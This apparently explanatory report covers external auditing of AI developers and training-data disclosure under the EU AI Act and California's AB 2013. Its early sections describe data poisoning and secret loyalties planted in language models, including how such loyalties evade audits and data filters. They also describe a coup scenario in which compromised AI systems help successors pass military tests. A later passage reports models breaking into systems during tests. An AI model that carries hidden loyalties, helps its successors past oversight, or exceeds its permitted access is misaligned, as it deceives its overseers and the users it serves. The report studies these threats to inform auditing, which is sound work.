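# External auditing of AI developers and disclosure of training data

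## What an audit, a disclosure and a hidden loyalty are

In an external audit, people outside an AI company examine what it has built and how. In disclosure, the company itself publishes or hands over information, such as what data it used. Both address the difficulty of knowing how a model was made. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI decide in private what their models learn, and a finished model contains no readable record of those decisions. Customers and governments see the model's answers, but cannot easily tell from them whether the developer, an employee or an intruder has shaped the model to serve a hidden purpose.

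### Making a model, and the places to tamper with it

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve the predictions. Much of that text comes from the public web and public code, after automatic filters have removed spam and duplicates. The pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant.

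Post-training then improves the model. Staff, contractors or other models write sample conversations, and the developer trains the model on them. Next, the model produces its own answers, people or automatic graders score them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training uses far less material than pretraining, but it strongly influences the model's manner, refusals and opinions. The term "training data" covers the material used in both stages.

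At deployment, the developer or a business that rents the model also places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. Changing them takes minutes and does not alter the weights. Users normally do not see them.

An attacker can tamper with pre-training without access to the company, because the company collects training data from the public web. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of how attackers could corrupt AI systems, recounts that a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put malicious text into public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. The study also cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which just 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion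 weights.

An insider has an easier task. Someone on the post-training team can add conversations to a dataset that colleagues rarely reread, or change the scoring. An intruder with stolen credentials can do the same, or can study the company's filters and then write public pages that pass them, which is the route Banerjee and Aarne imagine for a foreign intelligence service. The company's own leaders don't need to break in. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also lists a misaligned AI system, one whose training has given it goals that nobody intended, as a possible attacker.

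Anyone who tries to give a model a hidden loyalty has to consider timing, because later training can remove the effects of earlier training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a year-long training run, in which a change made in month nine has to survive months ten to twelve. Tampering at the very end would avoid this problem, but training hardly has an end, because companies keep updating their models after release.

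### Secret loyalties, backdoors and open policies

A model has a secret loyalty when somebody has deliberately caused it to advance a particular party's interests and has not disclosed this to the people who operate, audit or use it. The research agenda *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly this definition and calls the party the principal. The principal could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful actor.

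In an invented example, an engineer at an AI company takes money from Halden, a maker of transformers and switchgear for power grids, and secretly adds 400 conversations to a post-training set of two million. In each one, a user compares suppliers, and the assistant weighs them sensibly and favors Halden. Electricity companies that later ask the model for purchasing advice get answers slightly biased toward Halden, and neither they nor the AI company knows.

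If the AI company had announced that its model recommends Halden as a paid partner, the advice would be just as biased, but buyers could give it less weight or go elsewhere, and a regulator could object. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties like this, such as directives in a model spec, a developer's written description of how its model should behave. They think secret loyalties need technical methods, because whoever installs one designs it to escape that scrutiny.

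The border with backdoors is less clean. A backdoor in the ordinary sense ties a trigger to a response, and the attacker fixes both in advance: when a certain string appears, write insecure code. A secret loyalty is about who benefits, and it may or may not have a trigger. Kwon and colleagues therefore sort loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short notice from a research organisation, describes. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker chose to a continuous assessment of the situation by the model. Action breadth runs from one action laid down beforehand to whatever the model itself judges useful. For Halden, the extremes would look like this:

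| | One fixed action | The model picks the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | A certain part number in a tender document makes the model add a set sentence praising Halden | The same part number makes the model do whatever helps Halden most, such as leaving out a fault report |
| **The model judges the moment** | Whenever a reader seems able to influence a purchase, the model inserts the same recommendation | In every task the model looks for openings to help Halden, and holds back where someone might notice |

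A hidden loyalty with a narrow trigger and a fixed action is a backdoor that serves someone. One with broad activation and free choice of action is more like a human spy. Methods that search for a trigger fail on it because it has none, but it does have a beneficiary. Banerjee, who worries most about loyalties with broad activation or free choice of action, counts perhaps 25 high-priority principals, chiefly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every technical insider is included. An auditor can test for each by name, asking the model the same question about that person and about comparable people and looking for a difference. Halden would be on neither list, so an auditor who tested only the listed names would miss a loyalty to Halden.

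### Seizing power with loyal machines

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a much larger harm than biased purchasing advice. Anyone who wants to take over a state today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and their reluctance has been an important check on power. If AI systems do their work, whoever commands the systems no longer needs their cooperation. People would resist an army openly built to obey one man, and secret loyalties are a way to avoid that resistance.

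The path they find most worrying starts with the chief executive of an AI company, who replaces research staff with AI systems that follow the executive's orders and has them make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation designs the one after it, and eventually its descendants control military equipment. The armed forces' own tests may come too late, because earlier compromised systems can work hard to help their successors pass. The plotters need not automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

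All this assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy. The military route also assumes that the armed forces use such AI widely. In April 2025, the three authors acknowledged that secretly planting a loyalty in a prominent model would be very difficult at that point, because it took a great deal of technical work and researchers had only managed to train models in basic deception that was easy to discover. They expect automated research to remove that protection, since AI systems would do the work and few people would be left to see it.

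They therefore want alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives, with comprehensive access to the model's internals and training data. Ideally, auditors would also get the training code, the code that generated the data, the detailed history of changes to that code, and logs. They want this much access because planting a loyalty may take very specific techniques, which would be much easier to spot in code and data than in conversation. They would prefer the auditors to be independent third parties. If a company refuses outsiders full access, their fallback is an internal team that sees everything and an external team that sees less. This arrangement is weak in the case they fear most, where the internal team answers to whoever is suspected of planting the loyalty.

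They also worry that a company whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's could hide things that no outsider has the tools to find, so they want the strongest research models shared with auditors too. One of their less demanding proposals is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights right after training and stored in several safe places. If the code still matches later, nobody has altered the weights since. This check would miss Halden's 400 conversations, because they changed the weights during training, before anyone took the fingerprint.

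Nobody has publicly identified a deployed model with a deliberately planted secret loyalty, and Banerjee and Aarne themselves wrote in June 2026 that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf. Kwon and colleagues reply to this objection that the components of a secret loyalty already exist. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow loyalties into test models, which are deliberately given a hidden behaviour so that researchers can try to detect it. In July 2025, users found xAI's Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's stated views before it answered some political questions. The company described this as unintended, so the episode is not evidence of a plot, but it shows what such behaviour can look like in a real product.

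The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that hidden loyalties don't exist, because the usual tests would probably miss one. But there would also be no recorded cases if none existed, so the case for auditing has to rest on how large the possible harm is and how soon it could happen.

Banerjee tries to estimate when a hidden loyalty could become dangerous by naming three conditions that must all be met. First, the model has to acquire the loyalty the attacker intended, which Banerjee thinks is possible already or nearly so. Second, the model has to be capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to do serious damage. Banerjee expects this once models can automate AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. Third, the model has to hide the loyalty from its overseers. This condition is the least certain, because a developer can read a model's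 written reasoning and close off its private channels of communication, neither of which is possible with a human spy.

Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment. An attacker who uses an AI system that does research to plant a loyalty must give it instructions in more or less plain language, and the company can monitor those messages. A loyalty planted at one company is unlikely to exist at another, so models from several companies can check each other's work. Exposing a loyalty may also reveal who is behind it. But Banerjee also thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest, which would make this cross-checking much less useful.

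### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but the differences matter when a developer reports that outsiders have "tested" its model. An evaluation measures what a model does by giving it questions or tasks and recording the results, and the developer can run one alone. Verification settles whether a particular claim is true, for example that the developer trained the model on these files and no others. In an audit, an independent party uses information the public does not have to check a developer's claims and judge its systems and practices against a standard.

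In the Halden case, an evaluation might have the model rank grid suppliers a thousand times. Verification would check whether the two million conversations in the company's archive are the ones it used. The company would pass, because they are, and the 400 are among them. An audit would also examine who could edit the archive, whether anybody reviewed the edits, and whether the company describes its safeguards accurately to customers.

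How much an audit can find depends on what the auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs, and so can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly, and train it further to see what that reveals. With "outside-the-box" access, the auditor can see documents and data covering the developer's methods, code, training data, deployment details and internal test results.

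Black-box access is more useful than its low rank suggests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum an auditor should accept, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and works regardless of the system's internals. An auditor can also buy an ordinary subscription and query the public product under an assumed name, so a dishonest developer can't swap in a cleaner model. But to detect a hidden loyalty involving grid equipment, the auditor has to think to ask about grid equipment, and if the loyalty is triggered only by a specific part number, the auditor has to include that number.

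White-box access lets the auditor look inside the model for signs that it treats Halden differently from its competitors. But a loyalty may be hard to tell apart from ordinary knowledge about a firm, and the auditor depends on the developer to supply the weights that customers really use. White-box access usually does not include the training data, even under the broad definition in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which includes the source code and the training procedure. An auditor with documents and data could find the engineer's name beside the 400 conversations in the record of changes, if nobody had doctored the record. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers cannot interpret an audit properly unless the auditors state what access they had and which methods they used. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves.

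### The ladder of data transparency

Access to data comes in degrees. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, a standard document that states what a dataset contains and how and why someone assembled it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a companion document, the model card, which lists a finished model's intended uses and test results.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks such descriptions lowest on a five-level scale ordered by what the developer hands over.

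**Dataset description (level 1a).** The developer states how much data it used, what kinds of sources the data came from, whether it includes personal, copyrighted or synthetic material, and how the company cleaned it. A training-data summary, the public document that some laws now require, mostly fits this level. Halden's conversations make up 0.02 percent of the set. An honest description would read "two million sample conversations, written by staff and contractors", and would reveal nothing about them. Shen and colleagues call it extremely challenging to check even such general statements from the trained model alone, because a model can learn from a text without reproducing it.

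A **supply-chain description (level 1b)** covers how the data came to exist: when and from whom the developer collected it, under which licences and contracts, through which vendors, and who labelled it and for what pay. It includes provenance, the record of where data came from and how it changed. If Halden had worked through a labelling contractor, the contractor's name would appear, and an investigator who already suspected something would have a lead. If an engineer added files by hand, the paperwork would probably show nothing. False entries at this level tend to be discovered, if at all, when a worker or vendor who knows the truth complains.

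**Membership queries (level 2a).** An outsider submits a document and learns whether it was in the training data. Shen and colleagues note that no current policy requires this. An author could use such a query to check for her own book, but an auditor looking for poisoned data would already need a copy of the poisoned conversation to ask about it. Allowing keyword searches would help much more, since a search for "Halden" would find all 400 poisoned conversations, assuming that they use the name and that the developer runs the search honestly. Confirming the answers requires access to the data itself.

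**Partial access (level 2b).** The developer releases some of the data, or the instructions that generated it. Whether auditors receive any of Halden's conversations depends mostly on who picks the portion. If auditors draw conversations at random, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one of Halden's is about 1 − (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ, or 18 percent for a thousand conversations and 86 percent for ten thousand. The larger sample would contain two of them on average, and a reader would have to spot two reasonable-looking pieces of purchasing advice as odd among ten thousand texts. If the developer picks the sample, an insider can keep Halden's conversations out of it.

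**Full access (level 2c).** The auditors receive everything that went into one or more stages of training, validation or testing, so they can measure patterns across the whole set. If they counted which company comes out ahead in every conversation that compares suppliers, they would find Halden winning far too often, even if no single conversation looked suspicious.

Even then, the auditors are examining a copy that the developer gave them. Shen and colleagues separate two questions about it: whether the developer used the data it disclosed, and whether it disclosed all the data it used. Auditors can partly check the first by comparing the probability the model assigns to the disclosed text with the probability it assigns to text that was not in its training data, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. The second is much harder to check. Some methods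 can test whether a particular text influenced a model, but the auditor needs to have the text, and an engineer can prevent the test by deleting the 400 conversations from the copy.

Poisoned training data also need not mention its beneficiary. In an experiment called Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love the United Kingdom and had it write short answers to general questions. They removed every overt reference to the country and trained other models on what remained. Those models still favoured the United Kingdom. An AI judge that was told exactly how the attack worked and what to look for could not filter out the poisoned answers, and having a separate model reword every answer did not stop the attack either.

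## The European Union's required summary of training content

Lawmakers have so far required much less than full access to training data. The European Union and California make developers publish a description of it, which is the lowest level on Shen and colleagues' scale. Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, any company that puts a general-purpose model, one capable of many different tasks, on the European market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. This requirement also covers models that anyone can download for free.

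The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published on 24 July, sets out how much detail a summary must include. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, ran a consultation in 2024 and received more than 430 responses. The Act had already limited how much detail the template could require. Its preamble describes a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and that helps copyright holders and others enforce their rights while respecting trade secrets.

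Developers must also write technical documentation, which the public does not see. The European Commission explains that they give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. They also share some of it with companies that build products on the model. Annex XI of the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including where the training data came from, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and how many data points there were. Most developers of free, open-source models do not have to write this documentation, but they must still publish the summary.

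### What the form requires

| Part of the form | What the developer must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| **General information** | Its name, the model's version, any model it builds on, the kinds of data (text, images, audio, video), a size band for each, the languages, the latest collection date | Exact sizes and the mixture of sources |
| **Public datasets** | The name of each large one, with a link | The names of smaller ones, which it describes in general terms |
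| **Licensed datasets** | Whether it has commercial licences from rights holders, and for which kinds of data | Who the rights holders are |
| **Other private datasets** | Names that are already public knowledge, and a general description of the rest | All other names |
| **Scraped data** | Its crawlers' names and behavior, the collection period, the types of site, and the top tenth of domain names | The other domains, and individual pages |
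| **User data** | Whether it trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other products, and which products | The amount |
| **Synthetic data** | The marketed models whose output it trained on, and some information about any others | The output itself |
| **Other sources** | A narrative description, for example of material that people wrote or labelled for the developer | Anything more specific |
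| **Data processing** | How it respects copyright holders' opt-outs and removes illegal content | Its other filtering and selection |

The size bands are very wide. Text has three: under a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the material of its kind from public datasets, and the developer may not split a dataset to get under that threshold.

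The form requires the most detail about scraped content. The developer ranks the domains it scraped by how much content it took from each, and lists the top 10 percent. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. This rule applies only to pages collected by the developer or someone working for it. Many developers also use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, which counts as a public dataset because a third party compiles it. The developer has to name the archive and link to it, but doesn't have to list its domains. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped domains that aren't on the list, but developers may refuse.

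The summary covers data used in pre-training and in post-training, including fine-tuning and alignment. It need not cover documents retrieved while the model is answering, unless the model is also trained on them. The form groups data by source, not by stage of training, so a reader usually can't tell whether a given source supplied general knowledge or shaped the model's opinions. A developer that trains the model further on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference.

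### A year without enforcement

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. If they cannot reconstruct part of an old model's record, they may say so and explain why. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, a year after it took effect.

OpenAI released GPT-5 five days into that year, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller found that the documents released with the two models described their training data only very briefly, much as the documents for earlier versions had.

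This fits what developers were disclosing by choice. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly scorecard by academics at Stanford and other American universities. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern how a company acquired and processed its data and what the data contains. The team asked companies to submit their own reports, and gathered the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

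The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reports results on. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the team changed many indicators between editions, so some of the fall may come from harder questions. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed, so part of the fall is real.

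In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for the summaries that the law by then required, as they report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, using search engines and chatbots and then reading model pages, legal pages and technical reports, and found none. After widening the search to smaller developers, they had five documents by 12 January. One was doubtful, a file that Microsoft had placed beside its Phi-4 model. Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary, but it had much the same structure.

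To grade the five, they split the form into 242 metrics, each covering one piece of information, such as whether the developer gives its contact details. Each metric earns 1, 0.5 or 0 points, weighted by importance. The points feed into a transparency score, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, which covers whether a reader can access and understand it.

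| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The biggest problem was finding the summaries, since developers have no common place to put them. Most other faults were omissions. Hugging Face left out a field on synthetic data and put the answer in the next one, and SpeakLeash sent readers to outside papers for details of its public datasets. Asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. It also left out the section on user data.

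A summary can get a high grade without telling the reader much. Bria trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires very little, so it could earn an A for usefulness with a short document. The evaluators also worked only from the documents, so they could spot an evasive answer but would probably have given a high grade to a false one that was clear and complete.

### What changed when enforcement began

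Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand corrections to a summary and to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also require documents and other information under Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, an incorrect or misleading reply can lead to a fine. If the replies aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, and in serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU.

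The European Commission states that the AI Office may verify whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but will not go through individual works or check whether the developer trained on particular content. Checking for particular content matters most for detecting a planted loyalty.

The approaching deadline prompted developers to publish summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin keeps a public list of them, and AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) reported 39 on 7 August. One of them, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), is dated four days before enforcement began and labelled "v1". AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) assesses an earlier summary for the same model, dated 26 June, so the version number does not show what OpenAI changed.

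By the start of December the count had reached 80, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, and it included all six developers that had published nothing in January. Their grades are mediocre. The lab gives OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. Most of Anthropic's summaries and all of Meta's get a C and a D+. The summaries for Grok 4.5 and Mistral's models get a C on both measures, and DeepSeek-V4's gets a D+ on both. The best grades still go to small developers that advertise their openness, such as the French company Pleias.

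The lab also has a preliminary list of 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but don't, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some may not need their own, because one summary can cover several versions of a model. Four of IBM's Granite models are on the list, although IBM received the highest score ever on the voluntary index.

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned safety and security, including independent outside evaluation. Others went to companies that had neither published summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The two groups probably total more than 30 companies, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports, although Mondaq gives that figure for the second group alone. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said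 that about ten companies were asked about safety and about 20 about copyright and training data, in an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

The Commission may soon open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic on a matter separate from training summaries. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report of 5 December that cites Bloomberg, attributes the plans to the companies' models breaking into other organizations' systems during tests. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

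### What a large developer writes

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and is dated one day before the model reached the European market. It reports that OpenAI used more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, that OpenAI's crawler is called GPTBot, and that OpenAI collected the crawled material between about March 2013 and May 2026. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl.

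In the field for domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, such as technical repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". The form offers yes or no on commercial licences, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it. It describes its private datasets as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". It answers no when asked whether it trained on conversations with the model, and yes when asked the same about its other products, which include ChatGPT.

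OpenAI is not unusual in this. As of August, the AI Accountability Lab had found no developer that listed the specific websites it crawls. Most named Common Crawl but did not say which of its dated editions they used, which an outsider would need to know to look up a page. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block. The lab also objects to phrases such as "may use", because they leave unclear whether the company actually did what it describes.

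### Trade secrets against detail

Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets, and the European Commission set the level of detail with that in mind. The form requires more detail about public datasets, which are not secret, than about private ones. It requires the least about licensed data, because the rights holders already know about it from their contracts. It leaves out the exact mixture of sources and how a developer curates them, the details a competitor would most like to copy. There is also a security argument for leaving these out, since a description of a company's filters would help someone get poisoned pages past them.

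The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that a public list of sources may expose developers to lawsuits, which gives them another reason to keep their summaries brief.

The summary matters to rights holders largely because a publisher that sues over training has to prove that the developer used its work, and the AI Office won't settle that question for it. In a pending case, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice how copyright law applies. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the court but does not bind it, treats the questions about training as hypothetical, on the ground that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. A list of scraped domains is the kind of evidence that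 a publisher in this position lacks. Like Company did better on the chatbot's answers, because Szpunar thinks the chatbot presumably used the articles to produce them.

Researchers want detail for other reasons, such as predicting what a model will get wrong. According to Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the group proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets but got broad ranges. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal website, found Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a small open model with three billion weights all in the same range for dataset size.

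Developers have a much stronger case for keeping data mixtures and filters secret than for keeping domain names secret. A competitor could make some use of a ranked list of two million domains, but the Commission weighed that interest when it wrote the form and still required the list. Website owners can often see in their server logs which crawlers have visited, but not whether the developer trained on the content it took. Developers could tell them by answering requests about single domains, which would reveal little to competitors. The Commission could have required developers to answer such requests.

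### Testing the form on a planted loyalty

The summary has no field for what the data is supposed to teach. The AI company in the earlier example, whose engineer added 400 conversations favoring the equipment maker Halden, could therefore fill in every field truthfully without disclosing their purpose. A person wrote the conversations, so they belong under "other sources". In its two-sentence entry in that field for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on a wide variety of tasks, for example with the help of experienced professionals. The company in the example could truthfully write the same. If the engineer had used a model to write the conversations, they would belong under synthetic data, and the company would name that model.

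Most other routes Halden could have tried would be just as hard to see. If it had published slanted web pages for crawlers to find, its domain would appear only if it ranked in the top tenth of domains, and even then an equipment maker's website would look unremarkable. If it had passed a dataset through a broker, the company would name the dataset only if it was already publicly known. If it had licensed its technical archive to the company, the form would show ticks beside "Yes" and "Text".

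The synthetic-data field is more promising. The Phantom Transfer experiment showed that a model's bias can pass to models trained on its answers, even if those answers never mention the subject of the bias. If somebody later discovers that a widely used model has a secret loyalty, outsiders could use the published summaries to find other models trained on its output. This works only where the summary names the model. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names three of its own models but refers to others only as "specialized internal and third-party models."

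The voluntary index comes closer to addressing the problem in one respect, because it gives credit for disclosing the instructions companies give the people who write their training data. If Halden had bribed the company's management, and management had told contractors to favor Halden, honest disclosure of those instructions would reveal it, but an engineer working alone would leave no such instructions to disclose.

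A truthful summary would reveal so little that a developer with something to hide would seldom need to lie in one. If it did lie, an insider would be most likely to expose it. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a channel through which a developer's staff and contractors can report violations to the AI Office anonymously, and another for companies that build products on a model. The public complaint tool excludes the obligations in Article 53, so an electricity company that only used the model for purchasing advice would have no direct way to complain about a false summary.

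A tip from an insider would at least give the AI Office a reason to use its powers. The Office could demand the technical documentation and anything else it needed to judge the summary, though the documents would come from the company under suspicion. The threat of a fine should make an ordinary business careful, but it would matter much less to an executive planning the kind of takeover Forethought describes, and the engineer who took Halden's money would not pay it. The Office could also test the model directly, but without a tip its testers would have no particular reason to ask about switchgear.

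## California's training-data law and xAI's challenge to it

California passed its own disclosure law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites. It leaves more to the companies than the European law does, because it provides no official form and assigns no agency to read the summaries. Three days before the law took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the case is now before a federal appeals court.

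### What the law requires

The law applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use or substantially modifies one. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) notes that the law has no size threshold and no general exemption for models that anyone can download. It covers systems released since 1 January 2022, whether free or paid, and the developer must post a summary before each update that materially changes what a system does. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, counts testing, validation and fine-tuning as training, so it covers post-training data such as the 400 conversations that favored Halden.

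Three kinds of system are exempt: those whose only purpose is security and integrity, those used only to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and defense or national security systems available only to federal bodies. Everyone else must address twelve topics, which the law firm Goodwin lists in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026):

1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose
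3. The number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers
4. The types of data points
5. Whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. Whether they include personal information
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. Whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
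10. The period of collection, and whether collection continues
11. The dates the developer first used them
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data

California's second topic covers what the data is meant to teach, which the European form has no field for. An auditor who suspected a planted loyalty would want to know this, but in Halden's case the company's answer would not reveal the loyalty. Halden's engineer told nobody what the 400 conversations were for, so the company would write in good faith that its sample conversations teach the assistant to give helpful advice.

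The statute doesn't define "high-level summary". Shen and colleagues trace the phrase to the bill's passage through the legislature in 2024. Supporters argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data a product was trained on. Industry groups objected that the terms were vague and that the bill did too little to protect trade secrets. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", allowed ranges in place of exact counts, and narrowed the bill from AI in general to generative AI.

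Companies have also had to invent their own formats. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through the topics by number, while OpenAI wrote a few paragraphs. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising and search to YouTube and Gemini.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. It would probably be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state attorney general sue a business for up to $2,500 per violation, whereas the maximum fine in Europe is at least €15 million. Private parties can also sue, but according to Shen and colleagues, only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and they can win only a court order or restitution. An author would have to show that the developer's silence about her book harmed her, which is much harder than showing that the developer used the book.

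Some signs suggest that the state means to enforce the law. Popular AI reports that California's justice department has requested money to monitor compliance, and Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* describes the attorney general's investment in AI expertise.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI posted

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI describe the sources of their training data in similar terms. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Anthropic lists similar categories and adds that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler. xAI also names broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. Goodwin found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identifies any individual dataset.

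OpenAI reports that the training data for all its systems together amounts to "trillions of tokens". Anthropic reports "billions of tokens", which Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, considers ten thousand to a million times too low. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens, so Johnston is probably right that "billions" is far off for a leading developer. xAI gave a usable figure in Europe, ticking the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

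OpenAI has given different dates for its training data in California and Europe. It told Californians that it started collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. In its European summary for GPT-6 Astra, it dated its crawled material from about March 2013. Both statements may be defensible, because the earlier date could refer to pages that someone else archived before OpenAI existed. Readers can't tell whether this explains the difference, and no official is responsible for asking OpenAI.

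Anthropic's training-data disclosure doesn't give the period when the data was collected, and refers readers instead to the system card, the technical report Anthropic publishes with each model. Johnston looked for the period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 and didn't find it. Neither the disclosure nor the card gave the dates when the data was first used.

Most of the remaining answers are hedged. OpenAI says it uses data that "may be protected by copyright". Anthropic says its datasets may include aggregate consumer information to the extent that web pages or acquired datasets contain it, which would be true of any dataset. Asked about cleaning, OpenAI says it uses "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best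 safeguard against people using models to make biological and other weapons, and that outsiders need disclosure to know whether a developer has done it. Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's answer about cleaning whether it removed such data.

Johnston also ran Anthropic's statement through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, and it classified the whole document as AI-generated. More seriously, the statement doesn't mention that Anthropic had downloaded collections of pirated books, a fact that became public through a lawsuit. Johnston still thinks the statement may be the best of its kind.

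### xAI's case against the law

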